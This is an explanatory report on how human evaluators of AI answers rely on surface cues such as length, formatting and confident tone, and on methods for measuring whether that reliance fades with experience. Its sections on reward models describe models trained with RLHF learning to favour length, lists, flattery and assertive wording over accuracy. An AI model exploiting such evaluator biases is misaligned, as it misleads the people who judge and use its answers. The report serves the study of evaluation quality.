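# How human evaluators' reliance on surface heuristics changes with experience

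## What surface cues are and what counts as experience

Human evaluators read the output of an AI system and judge how good it is. Developers use these judgments to rank and train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Checking an answer takes time, so evaluators often judge it by its length, layout and tone, which they can see at a glance. It is harder to say whether they do this less as they gain experience, partly because "experience" can mean several different things.

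Suppose an evaluator compares two answers to the question of whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The first answers no in a single sentence. The second answers yes and adds a paragraph of supporting detail, including populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. The first answer is right. The second is wrong by its own figures, since 213 million is just under half of 430 million, but the evaluator has to read as far as the figures and do the division to notice. An evaluator in a hurry sees only that the second answer gives reasons and numbers and the first does not.

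*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults saw one response per question and then gave their own answer. Three of the twelve wrong answers with explanations contradicted themselves. Participants still agreed with those three 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. So some people noticed the contradictions, but most either missed them or did not care. Polish doesn't fully explain the agreement, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided.

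### Cues, reliance and validity

A surface cue is a feature of an output that an evaluator can see without checking the content, such as length, fluency, formatting or tone. Cue reliance is how much changing the cue shifts the evaluator's judgment when the content stays the same. Cue validity is how well the cue predicts the quality being judged in a given set of outputs.

The contrast between reliance and validity goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose "lens model" treats judgment as inference from imperfect signs. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates the model with an observer guessing a stranger's age. Grey hair, say, correlates to some degree with real age, and to some degree with the observer's guesses. Nothing guarantees that the two correlations match. (Brunswik's measure of cue use was itself a correlation. Cue reliance, as defined here, is stricter, because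 a careful evaluator's verdicts will correlate with length whenever the longer answers really are better.)

Using a cue is therefore not an error in itself. Length can reflect real detail, and sometimes it is a very good sign of quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to choose between pieces of legal work that an LLM had written to deliberately different standards. The piece written to the higher standard was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. Always picking the longer piece would therefore have matched the researchers' ranking almost every time, while the lawyers' choices matched it 66.9% of the time.

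Relying on a surface cue becomes a problem when evaluators trust it more than its validity warrants, and that validity can change. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that articulate prose was reasonable to trust when it took education and editing, but LLMs now produce it with almost no effort from the writer. For example, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), written job applications were informative before LLMs, and LLMs have disrupted that. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. After the tool arrived, the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job post and whether the employer called back fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. Reliance on a cue can evidently fall once the cue becomes easy to produce. However, those employers had money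 at stake, which most evaluators of AI output do not.

### What the main cues do to human judges

*JudgmentBench* tested the effect of length directly. Twelve of its lawyers rejudged 300 of their earlier pairs after the researchers had regenerated the weaker piece to be longer than the better one, which they left unchanged. The share of choices going to the better piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few judges (the 95% interval runs from 11 to 41 percentage points), and Yang and colleagues concede that the longer version may have contained more useful analysis. Longer responses also tend to win in large public collections of preference votes.

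In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied formatting using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, controlling for which models were competing and for headings, lists, emoji and code blocks. The figure dropped to 11% when they also controlled for length and features of the language, because long answers tend to be heavily formatted. These are correlations, and the votes record which answer people liked, not which was correct.

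An explanation has content that evaluators could check, but its mere presence can also act as a surface cue. When the system's answer was right and came without sources, Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation raised participants' agreement with it from 67.2% to 78.2%. It also raised agreement with wrong answers, from 78.2% to 82.8%. Participants became more confident even as their accuracy on those wrong answers fell from 21.8% to 17.2%, which is a failure of calibration, the match between evaluators' confidence and their accuracy. Without an explanation, clickable sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

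Fluent text sways evaluators partly because it is easy to read. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, draw on psychological research in which people more readily judge a statement true when it is easy to process, which can happen because it is repeated or spoken in a familiar accent. They connect this to the halo effect, where an overall impression colours ratings of particular qualities. A similar effect appears among evaluators of AI output. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, included some responses that had been written for a different request. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

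In the same paper, Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones, even though the assertive responses contained more. The researchers gave several LLMs a hidden instruction to respond either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers then marked the responses for errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. In the assertive responses, the researchers found factual errors 24.6% of the time, while the crowdworkers reported them 2.2% of the time. For cautious responses, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%.

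This may not be purely an effect of tone. The hidden instruction also changed the content, since cautious responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The researchers who supplied the "expert" verdicts also knew what they were looking for. Still, the gap between crowd and experts grew from 5 points to 22 as the tone became more assertive, which is hard to explain away. In these outputs, assertiveness was a sign of inaccuracy, but the crowdworkers treated it as a sign of accuracy. They hardly used linguistic complexity to judge errors, although it had some validity as a cue. The researchers found fewer factual errors in responses with complex language (18.6%) than in those with simple language (25.0%), but the crowdworkers' error reports barely differed between the two.

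Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that people relied heavily on strongly worded answers in all five languages studied, so the problem with tone is not limited to English. They also found that about 15% of the answers GPT-4o, a 2024 model, phrased with near-certainty were wrong. For two Llama models from the same year, accuracy was about the same however confident the phrasing.

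Even a noticed error may have little effect on an overall score. In another part of their study, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in responses and a separate group rate the same responses from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. A refusal to answer lowered the expected rating by 0.95 points, compared with 0.35 for a factual error.

### Five meanings of experience

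Evaluators can have five kinds of experience, and someone with a lot of one may have little of another. Exposure is having used or read AI outputs without being told which judgments of them were right, as when someone has used a chatbot every day for two years. Practice is repeating one judging task, such as comparing pairs of answers. Outcome feedback is learning after each judgment whether it was correct. Rater training is instruction, worked examples or practice ratings completed before any real judging begins. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject that the outputs are about, which a retired pharmacist can have without ever having graded anything.

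All five could honestly answer the advertisement, but their experience would prepare them differently for the job. Daily users learn what AI text looks like, but they may learn very little about when it is wrong, because a plausible error that nobody catches feels exactly like a correct answer. Similarly, an evaluator who keeps picking the longer answer and is never corrected only gets more practised at doing so. Feedback can show that a cue is misleading, but only in the outputs it covered, so the lesson may be out of date for a newer model. Trained evaluators learn the trainer's criteria but may not keep applying them when the work gets dull. Experts can check answers but won't necessarily do so, and in *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' judgments still varied with length even though they were evaluating work in their own profession.

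So a finding about one kind of experience does not carry over to another. If frequent chatbot users are as impressed by confident wording as everyone else, we can't conclude that evaluators who receive corrections on their mistakes would be too. Nor does improvement with feedback in a laboratory show that evaluators will improve on the job, though that inference is probably more tempting.

Studies do not always make it easy to separate different kinds of experience. For a preliminary study of 16 people, Kim and colleagues deliberately recruited participants who differed both in how much they knew about LLMs and in how often they used them. One self-described expert never used them, while several daily users claimed only moderate familiarity. Knowing how LLMs work is also different from knowing the subject of a question, such as Brazil. Their main experiment required participants to have completed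 at least 100 tasks on the recruitment platform, which is some practice, but at online tasks in general. Participants got no feedback during the experiment on whether their answers were right. Hosking and colleagues required a perfect approval record, which shows little more than that earlier clients accepted a person's work.

In the cover-letter study, the correlation with callbacks fell more for experienced employers. But employers who have hired many times have presumably also seen how their hires turned out, so this comparison can't be used to separate the effect of practice from that of outcome feedback.

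### Judging quality and detecting AI

A quality judgment is a decision about how good or correct an output is, or which of two outputs is better. A detection judgment is a decision about whether a person or an AI produced the output. The practical worry is about quality judgments, but much of the evidence on learning concerns detection, where it is easy to establish the right answer and give feedback.

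A surface cue can be useful for one judgment and worthless for another. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI, and found the AI text more readable in roughly 70% of cases. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, which misled them. Readers who received feedback partly unlearned this assumption, but they still found the AI texts more readable as often as before, and had no reason not to. They learned something about who writes smooth prose from the feedback, but not whether such prose is accurate.

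Judgments of a text's origin and its quality can still affect each other. *LLM or Human?* (2026) offered readers human-written, LLM-edited and LLM-generated versions of research abstracts. Overall, 45% preferred the edited version, and 27–28% preferred each of the others. Among readers who knew which was which, 55% preferred the edited version. Beliefs about a text's origin may therefore change opinions of its quality, and an evaluator who gets better at detecting LLM text might change their quality ratings without checking any more facts.

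### From preference label to reward model

Evaluators' habits matter beyond the evaluation itself because developers train models on the results. A preference label is a record that an evaluator preferred one output to another. Developers collect many such labels and fit a reward model to them, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score, r. In the standard formulation, the probability that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B is

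P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a function that turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Mistakes that point in different directions tend to cancel out over thousands of labels. A shared bias does not cancel. If most evaluators lean towards lists, lists get higher scores, and the language model produces more lists.

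Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for this path in the training data of several widely used reward models. Human annotators had chosen the answer with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had it. The researchers also built test pairs that exaggerated one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of a reward model (+0.36), so a reward model can depend on a cue more heavily than people do. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. They call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other aspects of their training.

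## How reliance on a surface cue is measured

To measure reliance on a surface cue, researchers need to know whether an evaluator would have judged an answer differently if it had the same content but were, for example, shorter or plainer. No one can judge the same answer for the first time at two lengths, so every method is indirect. Researchers can look for patterns in ordinary judgments, alter the answers, ask evaluators for their reasons, or record where evaluators look. The results can conflict, even on whether people like or dislike a cue.

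### The lens model

The oldest method takes judgments that people have already made and fits a regression, an equation that predicts each judgment from the cues. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, give the example of a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers from the number of floors and the buildings nearby. Brunswik's successors fit two equations to data like this, with the same cues X₁ to Xₖ in both:

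truth = b₁X₁ + … + bₖXₖ + error

judgment = w₁X₁ + … + wₖXₖ + error

Each b measures how useful a cue is for predicting the truth, and each w measures how much weight the judge gives that cue. With AI outputs, the truth might be an expert's score for correctness, and the cues might be length, headings and hedging words. If length has a large w but a small b, the evaluator relies on length too much.

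The lens model equation then breaks accuracy into parts:

r = G × R_truth × R_judge + C × √((1 − R_truth²)(1 − R_judge²))

Here r is accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth. R_truth is how well the cues predict the truth, and R_judge is how well they predict the judgments, which psychologists usually call consistency. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, so it is high when the judge weights the cues in the right pattern. C is the correlation between the two error terms, and it reflects any accuracy that the weighted cues don't account for. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average of only 0.08 for C in earlier research and leaves it out of its analysis.

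Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 0.6, R_truth is 0.7, R_judge is 0.8 and C is zero. Accuracy is then 0.34. If the judge becomes more consistent and R_judge rises to 0.95, accuracy rises to 0.40, even though the judge still weights the cues in the same pattern. Accuracy would rise by the same amount if G rose to 0.71 and R_judge stayed at 0.8. Someone who sees only the accuracy figures can't tell which change occurred.

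The breakdown helps show why judgments are inaccurate. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a study in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. Their judgments correlated at −0.001 with how long the patients lived. That could mean that the pathologists weighted the features of the slides badly, that they were erratic, or that the slides held little information about survival. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, nurses assessed patients less accurately in physical simulations than in written cases. G was lower in the simulations and consistency was about the same, so the drop in accuracy came from how the nurses weighted the signs.

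The model fits AI evaluation less well. If every cue in the equations is a surface cue, an evaluator who starts checking facts becomes harder to predict from the cues, and R_judge falls. This looks like growing inconsistency, even though a developer would want evaluators to check facts. C should rise at the same time, which is a reason to keep it here. The model also assumes that a judge applies one fixed set of weights. Scholten and colleagues object to this assumption because people change their weights as they learn.

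### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The lens model needs a known truth, and most preference data has none. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, is the best-known case. Its operators publish a ranking based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a skill score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced "style control", which adds terms for surface cues. With length alone, the formula is

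P(A beats B) = σ(skill_A − skill_B + g·z), where z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B).

As in the reward-model formula, σ turns any number into a probability. The number g is the weight voters give to length. To get z, the formula divides the difference in length by the summed length, because 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter more in a short answer. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33.

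Evaluators compare the same two models on many questions, and the gap in length between the models' answers varies. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual, the length coefficient g is positive. The fitting procedure estimates g and all the skill scores together. Researchers can also use regression for detection judgments, with readability and style as the cues.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added the number of emoji and the answer's tone, which an LLM sorted into five categories. Length had by far the largest coefficient in both analyses.

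| Cue | LMSYS, 2024 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

LMSYS rescales each cue again before fitting, so these coefficients do not multiply the raw z. If the new unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than that of an equally strong model would win about 56% of votes. That is enough to move models a long way up or down a crowded ranking. With all four controls from 2024 in place, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The company that now runs the site still offers style-controlled rankings and has published the code in LMArena's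 *Arena-Rank*.

The length coefficient fell from 0.249 to 0.238, but the later analysis controlled for more cues and covered different models, and probably different voters too, so the drop may not mean that voters had become slightly less impressed by length. The choice of controls can change a coefficient a great deal. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, compared with 0.031 when length was included. The higher figure included some of the effect of length, and the length coefficient may likewise include the effect of something that nobody measured.

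Differences in answer quality can confound the measured effect of length. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through its reasoning step by step, which makes it longer and may also make it better. Some researchers therefore try to measure content separately. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) includes an automatic estimate of how much of each answer's content is missing from the other answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), on medical answers, separates safety scores from surface features and from behaviour such as refusing to answer. The preferred answers in that study were longer but tended to score lower on the safety-critical criteria, so it would be hard to argue that evaluators preferred longer answers because they were safer. Even with such controls, the coefficient for length can still include the effect of any merit that the quality scores miss.

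Regression can be nearly useless when a cue is very closely correlated with quality. In the legal work that Yang and colleagues collected for *JudgmentBench*, the longer piece was almost always the better one. When the researchers reversed which piece was longer, the share of choices going to the better piece fell by 27 percentage points. Sorting the original comparisons by the difference in word count gave little sign of this effect. Lawyers chose the better piece 64.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words), with no clear trend in between. Perhaps the lawyers noticed which piece was longer but paid little attention to how much longer it was. A term like g·z, which assumes that the effect grows steadily with the gap, would mostly fail to capture that.

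### Controlled edits

That reversal is an example of the second approach, which is to change the cue deliberately. Yang and colleagues set the length of each rewritten piece so as to turn the gap around. If the excellent piece had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version of the weaker one had to have about 2,000. The researchers then split the lawyers' preference for the better piece into a part due to length, L, and a remainder, Q:

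before: 70.3% = 50% + Q + L

after: 43.7% = 50% + Q − L

This gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about two thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The 95% interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%, so length could account for anywhere from 43% to 94% of the advantage. The calculation also assumes that the second version was longer but no better than the first. If it contained more useful analysis, part of L reflects quality.

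Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite an existing answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove the feature. People compared these two versions without seeing the original. Because both versions had been rewritten, rewriting itself should not have favoured either. For each feature, the researchers collected three judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority view.

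People favoured the longer version 33.7% of the time and the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time. But when only one of the two answers in a sample of ordinary preference data contained jargon, annotators had picked it 54.4% of the time. So people appear to dislike jargon strongly by the first method but like it mildly by the second.

The two figures probably measure different things. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with technical knowledge, but the edits added the terms without the knowledge. One of the paper's examples turns a plain remark about blood pressure and body weight into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis", which most people would reject whatever they thought of jargon in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may also notice a feature more when nothing else differs. An edit therefore shows how people react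 to that amount of the cue in that kind of text, and a smaller amount may not have a weaker version of the same effect.

It is also difficult to change only one feature of an answer. GPT-4o was told to lengthen answers and "change *nothing* else", but the paper's example of a lengthened answer about exercise also mentions jogging, a 30-minute daily minimum and cortisol. A reader who preferred it might have wanted those details. Participants in four of the five studies could judge at most three pairs each, which helps to keep the sample varied but makes it impossible to see anyone's habits change with experience.

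Labels are easier to manipulate than length because researchers can change a label without changing the answer. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people without medical backgrounds 12 answers each to health questions. Each answer was labeled as either written by a human or generated by AI, and the label was sometimes false. No participant saw the same answer under both labels. Average trust was 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. The effect is small, but it is hard to attribute to content because the same answers appeared under both labels.

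### Crossing quality with length

Sun and colleagues also varied who had really written the answer, a health professional or GPT-4o, and paired each source with each label. Psychologists call this a factorial design. The human label added 0.11 points to trust in the professionals' answers and 0.14 to trust in GPT-4o's, so it worked about equally well on both. Participants trusted GPT-4o's answers more overall, by 0.23 points. (The paper's text describes this as the smaller of the two effects, although the averages it reports suggest otherwise.)

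The equivalent experiment for length uses four kinds of answer: strong and short, strong and long, weak and short, and weak and long. With equal numbers of each, length is unrelated to quality in that set, so any credit evaluators give for it is unearned. The design can also show whether strong or weak answers gain more from length. In an invented example, padding raises the average rating of strong answers from 4.0 to 4.2 and of weak answers from 2.0 to 3.2. The average effect is 0.7 points, but most of it comes from weak answers, so the padding is mainly hiding faults. Researchers have run this kind of experiment on essay markers.

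Producing the four kinds of answer is the hard part, because a short answer to a question that needs detail is not strong, however well it is written. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) addresses a similar problem in image descriptions, where longer descriptions tend to be more specific. It edited descriptions to separate length from specificity, asked people which ones they preferred, and asked in another experiment how specific the descriptions were. Without a check like the specificity experiment, readers have to trust that an edit did not change the content.

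A balanced set also differs from most real work, where longer answers are usually better. Evaluators who notice that length doesn't predict quality in the experiment may stop using it there and go back to it afterwards.

### Stated reasons

Researchers can also ask evaluators why they chose as they did. Two people sort the reasons into categories such as accuracy, detail and layout, check how often they agree with each other, and count the reasons in each category. This method is inexpensive and can reveal cues that researchers hadn't thought to include in a regression. Researchers have used it to compare evaluators' reasons before and after training.

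People can give sincere reasons for choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online participants compared AI responses, and researchers secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one 200 times. Some participants accepted the swap and justified the response they had rejected. Others did not report a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so stated reasons are not always invented after the fact. A third group offered only vague praise, and none of these three kinds of reason would look unusual in the recorded data.

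Studies of experience can't rely on stated reasons alone, because evaluators learn which reasons their employers like to hear. After a course that warns against rewarding length, fewer people will write "more detailed" in the comment box. Some of those who stop will have changed how they judge, while others will have changed only how they explain their judgments. Researchers can tell the difference by also giving them edited pairs.

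### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records where people look and for how long. Sun and colleagues counted how often participants' eyes came to rest on the label and on the answer. Participants looked at the label more often when it attributed the answer to a human, and at the answer more often when the label attributed it to AI. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that people examine a text more closely when its source lowers their trust. That is plausible, but people also look longer at text that confuses them, and Sun and colleagues themselves treat gaze as a correlate of judgment, not an explanation of it.

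Gaze data also allows many comparisons, because researchers can measure attention in several ways in each of several areas. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), one effect of the label on gaze had a p-value of 0.015 before correction for the number of tests and 0.055 after it, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Eye tracking is less suited to measuring reliance on length or tone than on a label, which occupies one spot on the screen. An evaluator can notice an answer's length without looking at any particular part of it, and a longer answer takes more time to read whether or not its length impresses the reader. Eye tracking is better at showing what an evaluator did not read. If someone never looked at the population figures for Brazil and South America, they can't have done the division that exposed the wrong answer.

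*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses mouse tracking to follow how annotators read two responses. In one example, about seasoning beef patties, attention concentrated on a strange remark in the winning response about using mayonnaise as a weapon. The tracking doesn't show whether the remark helped that response win or nearly made it lose. Such records are even harder to interpret for experienced annotators, who may skim because they know where the mistakes usually are or because they are bored.

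### Accuracy and calibration

When researchers know the right answers, they can measure accuracy, or how often evaluators choose those answers. Most people care about accuracy most, but it is a poor measure of reliance. Imagine an evaluator who picks the longer answer 80% of the time, regardless of content. If the longer answer is right in half of the pairs, the evaluator is right 50% of the time. If it is right in three quarters of the pairs in a new batch, accuracy rises to 65% (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), even though the evaluator has learned nothing.

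Reliance can also fall while accuracy gets worse. Suppose the longer answer is right in 90% of pairs, so the same evaluator scores 74%. After someone warns them about length, they stop using it, but they don't know the subject well enough to check the answers, so they guess. Their reliance on length drops to zero, and their accuracy to 50%.

Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the cue points to the right answer and pairs where it points to the wrong one. The imaginary evaluator scored 80% on the first kind and 20% on the second before the warning, and 50% on both after it. The gap between the two scores measures reliance, and it does not depend on how many pairs of each kind are in the batch.

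Random inconsistency also affects accuracy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If all the comparisons were equally hard and the two sessions were independent, people would have gone against their own usual preference about one time in five. Evaluators who become more consistent with practice may therefore become more accurate without relying less on length, as in the lens model example.

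A calibration curve compares confidence with accuracy. Researchers group together all the judgments that evaluators made with, say, 80% confidence, work out how many were right, and repeat this for each level of confidence. For perfectly calibrated evaluators, 80% of that group would be right. Over-reliance on a cue should show up as too much confidence in the pairs where the cue misleads, so it helps to draw a separate curve for those. But evaluators can improve their calibration just by becoming less sure of themselves, while they go on choosing the longer answer as often as before. (Bharadwaj and colleagues use "miscalibration" for something else, namely how often an AI model's preference differs from that of most people.)

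### Measuring a change

To find out whether reliance changes with experience, researchers can add one more term to the regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(skill_A − skill_B + g·z + h·z·e)

Here e is the evaluator's experience, for instance the number of judgments they have made. The weight on length is now g + h·e, so a negative h means reliance falls as experience grows. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. In the invented example below, e counts hundreds of judgments, g is 2.0 and h is −0.5. The last column gives the chance that the evaluator picks a 40-token answer over an equally good 20-token one.

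| Judgments already made | Weight on length | Chance of picking the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 66% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 58% |

Even in this tidy example, 200 judgments of practice change the result by only 8 percentage points, and real data is much noisier. A study large enough to show that evaluators favour long answers may be far too small to show that this preference weakens with practice.

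The coefficients in this kind of regression measure how strongly a cue sways people relative to the randomness in their choices. When evaluators become more consistent, all the coefficients grow, including the one for length. Suppose that with practice the coefficient for quality rises from 1 to 2 and the one for length rises from 1 to 1.5. Length now counts for less relative to quality, but a researcher who looked only at the length coefficient would think it had become more important. Researchers therefore need to include a measure of quality in the regression, along with its interaction with experience.

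*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, includes a test of this type. Two annotators marked which examples they found annoying, in two batches. One became harsher, marking 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The gap under study showed no sign of changing between batches for either annotator (p = 0.82 and p = 0.54). So an evaluator can become stricter overall without responding to different things, although with only two annotators, a high p-value is weak evidence that nothing changed.

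The same study included hidden repeats, and the annotators gave the same label again in 61 and 67 of 80 cases. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses repeats on a larger scale, with annotators labelling the same material before and after a long period of practice. Repeats rule out differences between people and between items, but a changed label could reflect either learning or a mistake. To tell whether the changes were improvements, researchers need a known right answer or a cue that they have manipulated.

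### What can pass for learning

The link between length and quality is a bigger problem when comparing evaluators with different levels of experience. Suppose experienced evaluators are better at recognising useful detail, and useful detail makes answers longer. They will choose longer answers more often than novices do because of the detail in them. In a regression with no measure of quality, they will appear to rely more on length.

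A group's average reliance on a cue can also change because some evaluators leave. If 50 evaluators pick the longer answer 80% of the time and another 50 pick it 60% of the time, the average is 70%. If 40 of the first group then quit or fail quality checks, the average falls to about 63%, although no individual evaluator has changed. Researchers can avoid mistaking this drop for an effect of experience by comparing the later judgments of the evaluators who stayed with their own earlier ones.

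Differences in recruitment can have a similar effect. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) recruited online annotators in several rounds and found that people who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer. The paper could not explain the difference, and its later studies recruited everyone at once. If someone had compared the early recruits with the newcomers halfway through, the early recruits would have looked better, and the difference could easily have been attributed to practice.

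Finally, the models change while the evaluators are gaining experience. Chen and colleagues noticed that newer models on Chatbot Arena sounded more emotionally expressive than older ones. If models' answers also become more similar in length, evaluators will have fewer chances to favour the longer one, and a simple count of how often they do so may fall even if their reliance on length has not changed. One safeguard is to set aside a pool of answer pairs at the start and mix some of them into each month's work, unannounced and in random order. Evaluators should get pairs they have not seen before, because they may remember their earlier votes.

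## When experience should improve judgment, in theory

Psychologists have studied how people learn which cues to trust since the 1950s, mostly with tasks much simpler than grading AI answers. Their theories predict that evaluators can learn to rely less on length or tone with practice, but only under conditions that a lot of grading work probably doesn't meet.

### Learning from errors

The standard experiment is called multiple-cue probability learning. In each trial, a participant sees several cues, predicts an outcome and then learns the actual outcome. No cue is perfectly reliable, so the participant has to learn how much weight to give each one. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) describes a 1965 version in which 72 students looked at cards showing a circle and predicted the number on the back from the circle's size, the position of a line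 across it and the position of a pointer on its edge.

People tend to learn such tasks slowly but fairly well. In another experiment that Holzworth summarises, 57 people made 200 predictions from three cues. The ideal weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the participants' weights were about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, so they ranked the cues correctly but gave the best too little weight and the worst too much. Useless cues are also hard to ignore completely. In a study of 595 students, irrelevant cues did less harm as the trials went on, but still did some after 400 trials.

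One common explanation is error correction. After each case, the learner adjusts the weight of every cue that was present:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (outcome − prediction) × cue

The weights go up when the outcome is higher than predicted and down when it is lower. The learning rate sets how far they move. *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* (Mi and Summerfield, 2026) uses a rule of this form to model how people learn.

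Suppose length is the only cue, and an evaluator gives it a weight of 0.6 when the true weight is 0.1. Each round of feedback covers a batch of answers, because a single long answer might happen to be right and push the weight the wrong way. On average, the rule moves the weight a fixed fraction of the way towards the true weight. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first round lowers the weight by 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.1.

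| Rounds | Weight with feedback | Weight without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.356 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.6 |

Each round removes a fifth of the remaining error, so progress slows over time. Without feedback, the evaluator can't detect the error, and the weight stays at 0.6 however many answers they read.

Suppose that after ten rounds the evaluator starts grading a new model, whose answers are longer only when they contain more information. The correct weight on length is now 0.5, so the evaluator's 0.154 is too low by about 0.35. A colleague who never had any feedback and still uses 0.6 is off by only 0.1. The evaluator needs six rounds of feedback on the new model to get closer to 0.5 than the colleague.

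Real people lag in a similar way. In one of the experiments in Holzworth's bibliography, 29 nurses made predictions from three cues with weights of two thirds, one third and zero. They ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials. After 100 trials, the researchers swapped the weights of the best and worst cues. The nurses didn't learn the new ranking until the third block of 20 trials, although they saw the outcome after every prediction. *Learning in a changing environment* reports that people respond to gradual changes as well as abrupt ones. But they may never make full use of a cue that becomes informative late. In experiments with 446 students, those who encountered a useful cue partway through used it less than those who had it from the start, and a longer delay widened the gap.

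AI answers are also difficult to learn from because they present several cues at once. If a long, confident, neatly formatted answer turns out to be wrong, the evaluator can't tell from that which feature to distrust. Mi and Summerfield tested the effect of combining cues by asking people to predict sun or rain from geometric shapes. One group trained on one shape at a time and another on three at once. Both groups then practised briefly with three shapes and took the same test. The single-shape group did better, even though it had less experience with the kind of trial in the test. The result held in two further experiments.

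Their explanation is that people who see several cues together often adjust the weight of each as if it alone had produced the outcome. Suppose an answer is both long and detailed, the evaluator gives each feature a weight of 0.4, and the answer deserves a score of 0.6. The combined prediction was 0.8, which was too high, so both weights should fall. But an evaluator who considers only length compares 0.4 with 0.6, concludes that the prediction was too low, and gives length more weight. Pairs of answers that differ in a single feature would avoid this problem. Researchers already build such pairs to measure reliance, and the pairs might be just as useful for teaching.

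### Kind and wicked environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was known for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before predicting that they had the disease, and he was always right, because his hands were spreading it. He got plenty of feedback, and it seemed to confirm his diagnoses.

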